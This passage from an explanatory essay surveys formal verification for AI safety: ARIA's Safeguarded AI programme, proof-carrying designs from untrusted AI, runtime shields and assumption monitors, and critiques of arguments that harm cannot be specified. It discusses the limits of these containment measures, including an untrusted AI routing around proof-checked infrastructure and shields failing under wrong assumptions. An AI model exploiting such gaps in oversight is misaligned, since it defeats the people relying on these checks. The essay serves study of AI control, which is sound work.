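Omohundro then described a narrower aim: protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. An untrusted AI could submit a design with a proof, and people would use the design only if a trusted program accepted the proof. They would not need to understand the AI. But this would not protect against an AI that could build or use other infrastructure.

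Dickson also asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Inspectors might have to take it apart, and a user of an online chatbot can't inspect anything. Ammann treats this as an open problem too, and lists secure supply chains and cryptographic proofs among possible remedies.

### The state of the work in 2026

Dalrymple's programme has changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave it £59 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). ARIA originally set aside £18 million to develop specialised AI for producing verified systems. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA cancelled this work because general AI models were improving faster than expected and would soon have many of the same abilities.

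The programme had also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement has become less likely. The programme now focuses on general tools for modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. In May 2026 it offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building verified systems, and £2 million to £3 million for a team to attack them.

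One of the funded projects, Donaldson's Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models. The specification is unusually clear because a model's weights and the preceding text determine how to compute the next token. A proof would show that the software performs this computation correctly, but not whether the resulting text is harmful.

Dickson expected AI to help more with proofs than with models and specifications, and proponents now describe a similar imbalance. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. Donaldson warns that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in a specification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says quantitative verification is not yet common or practical for the most advanced AI systems.

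### Shields

Instead of verifying a learned system, engineers can sometimes check its actions while it runs. A shield is a program that blocks or replaces any proposed action that would break a formal rule. The self-rewriting door controller had a shield, a fixed outer program that opened the door in a fire regardless of what the inner program proposed. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) contrasts shields with rewards, which encourage a system to follow a rule but let it trade the rule off against other goals.

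The guarantee depends on assumptions about the environment. For example, the earlier stopping-distance rule assumes that a car can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second, a shield that enforces this rule brakes 40 metres from an obstacle, and the car stops just in time. On ice, the same brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second. The car would then need 100 metres to stop, and would hit the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 2 × 40), or about 15 metres per second, even though the shield had followed its rule exactly.

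Designers could assume ice at all times, but the car would then brake much too early on dry roads. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup controller if they don't. In this example, the monitor has to detect the ice while the obstacle is still at least 100 metres away.

A shield also depends on what its inputs mean. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. The network might learn to report pedestrians as red lights, since the correct action is the same for both. If engineers then use the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights, the ambulance may drive into pedestrians without breaking its formal rule.

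When a verifier can't certify every input, a shield can take over on the rest. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) uses a verifier that limits, with a stated confidence, the share of wrongly certified inputs. Suppose that share is at most 0.1% and the shield is safe. A robot that meets all inputs equally often then breaks the rule at most 0.1% of the time. But if it meets some inputs 100 times as often as that, and those are the wrongly certified ones, it could break the rule up to 10% of the time.

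### Whether ambiguity makes harm impossible to specify

All these methods need a specification, and Robin Young argues that for harm a complete one cannot exist. Hasan's incompleteness argument concerned what a verifier can prove, while Young's concerns what a specification can contain. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, writes H(O) for the uncertainty, in bits, about what is truly harmful, and I(O; I) for the amount of that uncertainty that a specification removes. The central theorem states that

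I(O; I) < H(O)

whenever harm is "external" to the specification. The proof sketch reasons that something external contains information that the specification lacks, so the specification can't determine it completely.

If "external" means only that the truth exists outside the document, the theorem is false. The owners' wishes for the door exist outside any document, but if all 256 possible tables are equally likely before the owners state them, the uncertainty is 8 bits, and writing down the eight outputs removes all of it. If "external" means that the specification doesn't fully determine the truth, the theorem assumes what it is supposed to prove. A later version appeals to the data processing inequality, which states that processing data can't add information about its source. That inequality shows that I(O; I) is at most H(O), but not that it is smaller.

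Young's conclusion may still be true of harm. For example, a doctor may have to choose between treating one severely injured patient and five with moderate injuries. People disagree about which choice does less harm, and no document records an answer that everyone accepts. But this disagreement is evidence about one concept, and adding information theory doesn't make it a proof.

Even an incomplete specification can exclude harm. Suppose four of eight equally likely situations are harmful, and a cautious specification permits only two of the harmless ones. A system that obeys it never causes harm, but the specification removes only 0.31 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a situation is harmful, because it also forbids the other two harmless situations. A specification that permits exactly the four harmful situations removes the whole bit, because reversing it shows which situations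 are harmless. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of alignment, with higher values better. In this example, the specification that permits only harmful situations scores higher than the one that permits only harmless ones.

Young also conjectures that no system can certify its own avoidance of harm if the concept of harm is ambiguous. The supporting argument uses Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. But a verifier can prove that a door opens in a fire without proving its own reliability, and a separate verifier can check the system instead.

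### Finding a consistent reading of ambiguous rules

Young (2025) proves in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that deciding whether a set of ambiguous rules has any consistent reading is NP-complete. Each ambiguous term in the rules has two possible meanings, and constraints limit which meanings can go together. The proof turns each variable of a 3-SAT formula into an ambiguous term and each clause into a constraint.

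The result is plausible for this simplified problem, but Young infers from it that any practical system that judges its compliance quickly must use heuristics and leave some cases unchecked. That follows only if P ≠ NP and the system has to handle every possible set of rules. A particular document might have 20 ambiguous terms, each with two possible meanings, which gives 1,048,576 combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all. Marra and colleagues note that programs for solving such logic problems can handle millions of variables. The people who write the rules can also supply the reading by defining their terms, since checking a given reading is easy even when finding one is hard.

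Finding a consistent reading may not help either, because the reading can be wrong. Marra and colleagues describe a network that takes three pictures of digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by classifying every picture as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

A certificate can avoid choosing between readings by covering only what they have in common. Suppose "open in an emergency" may refer to fires alone or to fires and alarms. Both readings require the door to open in a fire, so a proof that it does is useful whichever reading is right, although it doesn't settle what the door should do when only the alarm is on. Neither of Young's arguments rules out such partial guarantees.

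Young's alternative is hardware that limits a robot's speed, force and reach whatever the software does, as a circuit breaker limits current. Such limits are much easier to define than harm, but they also give only a partial guarantee. A robot arm too weak to injure anyone directly can still cause harm by turning on a stove.
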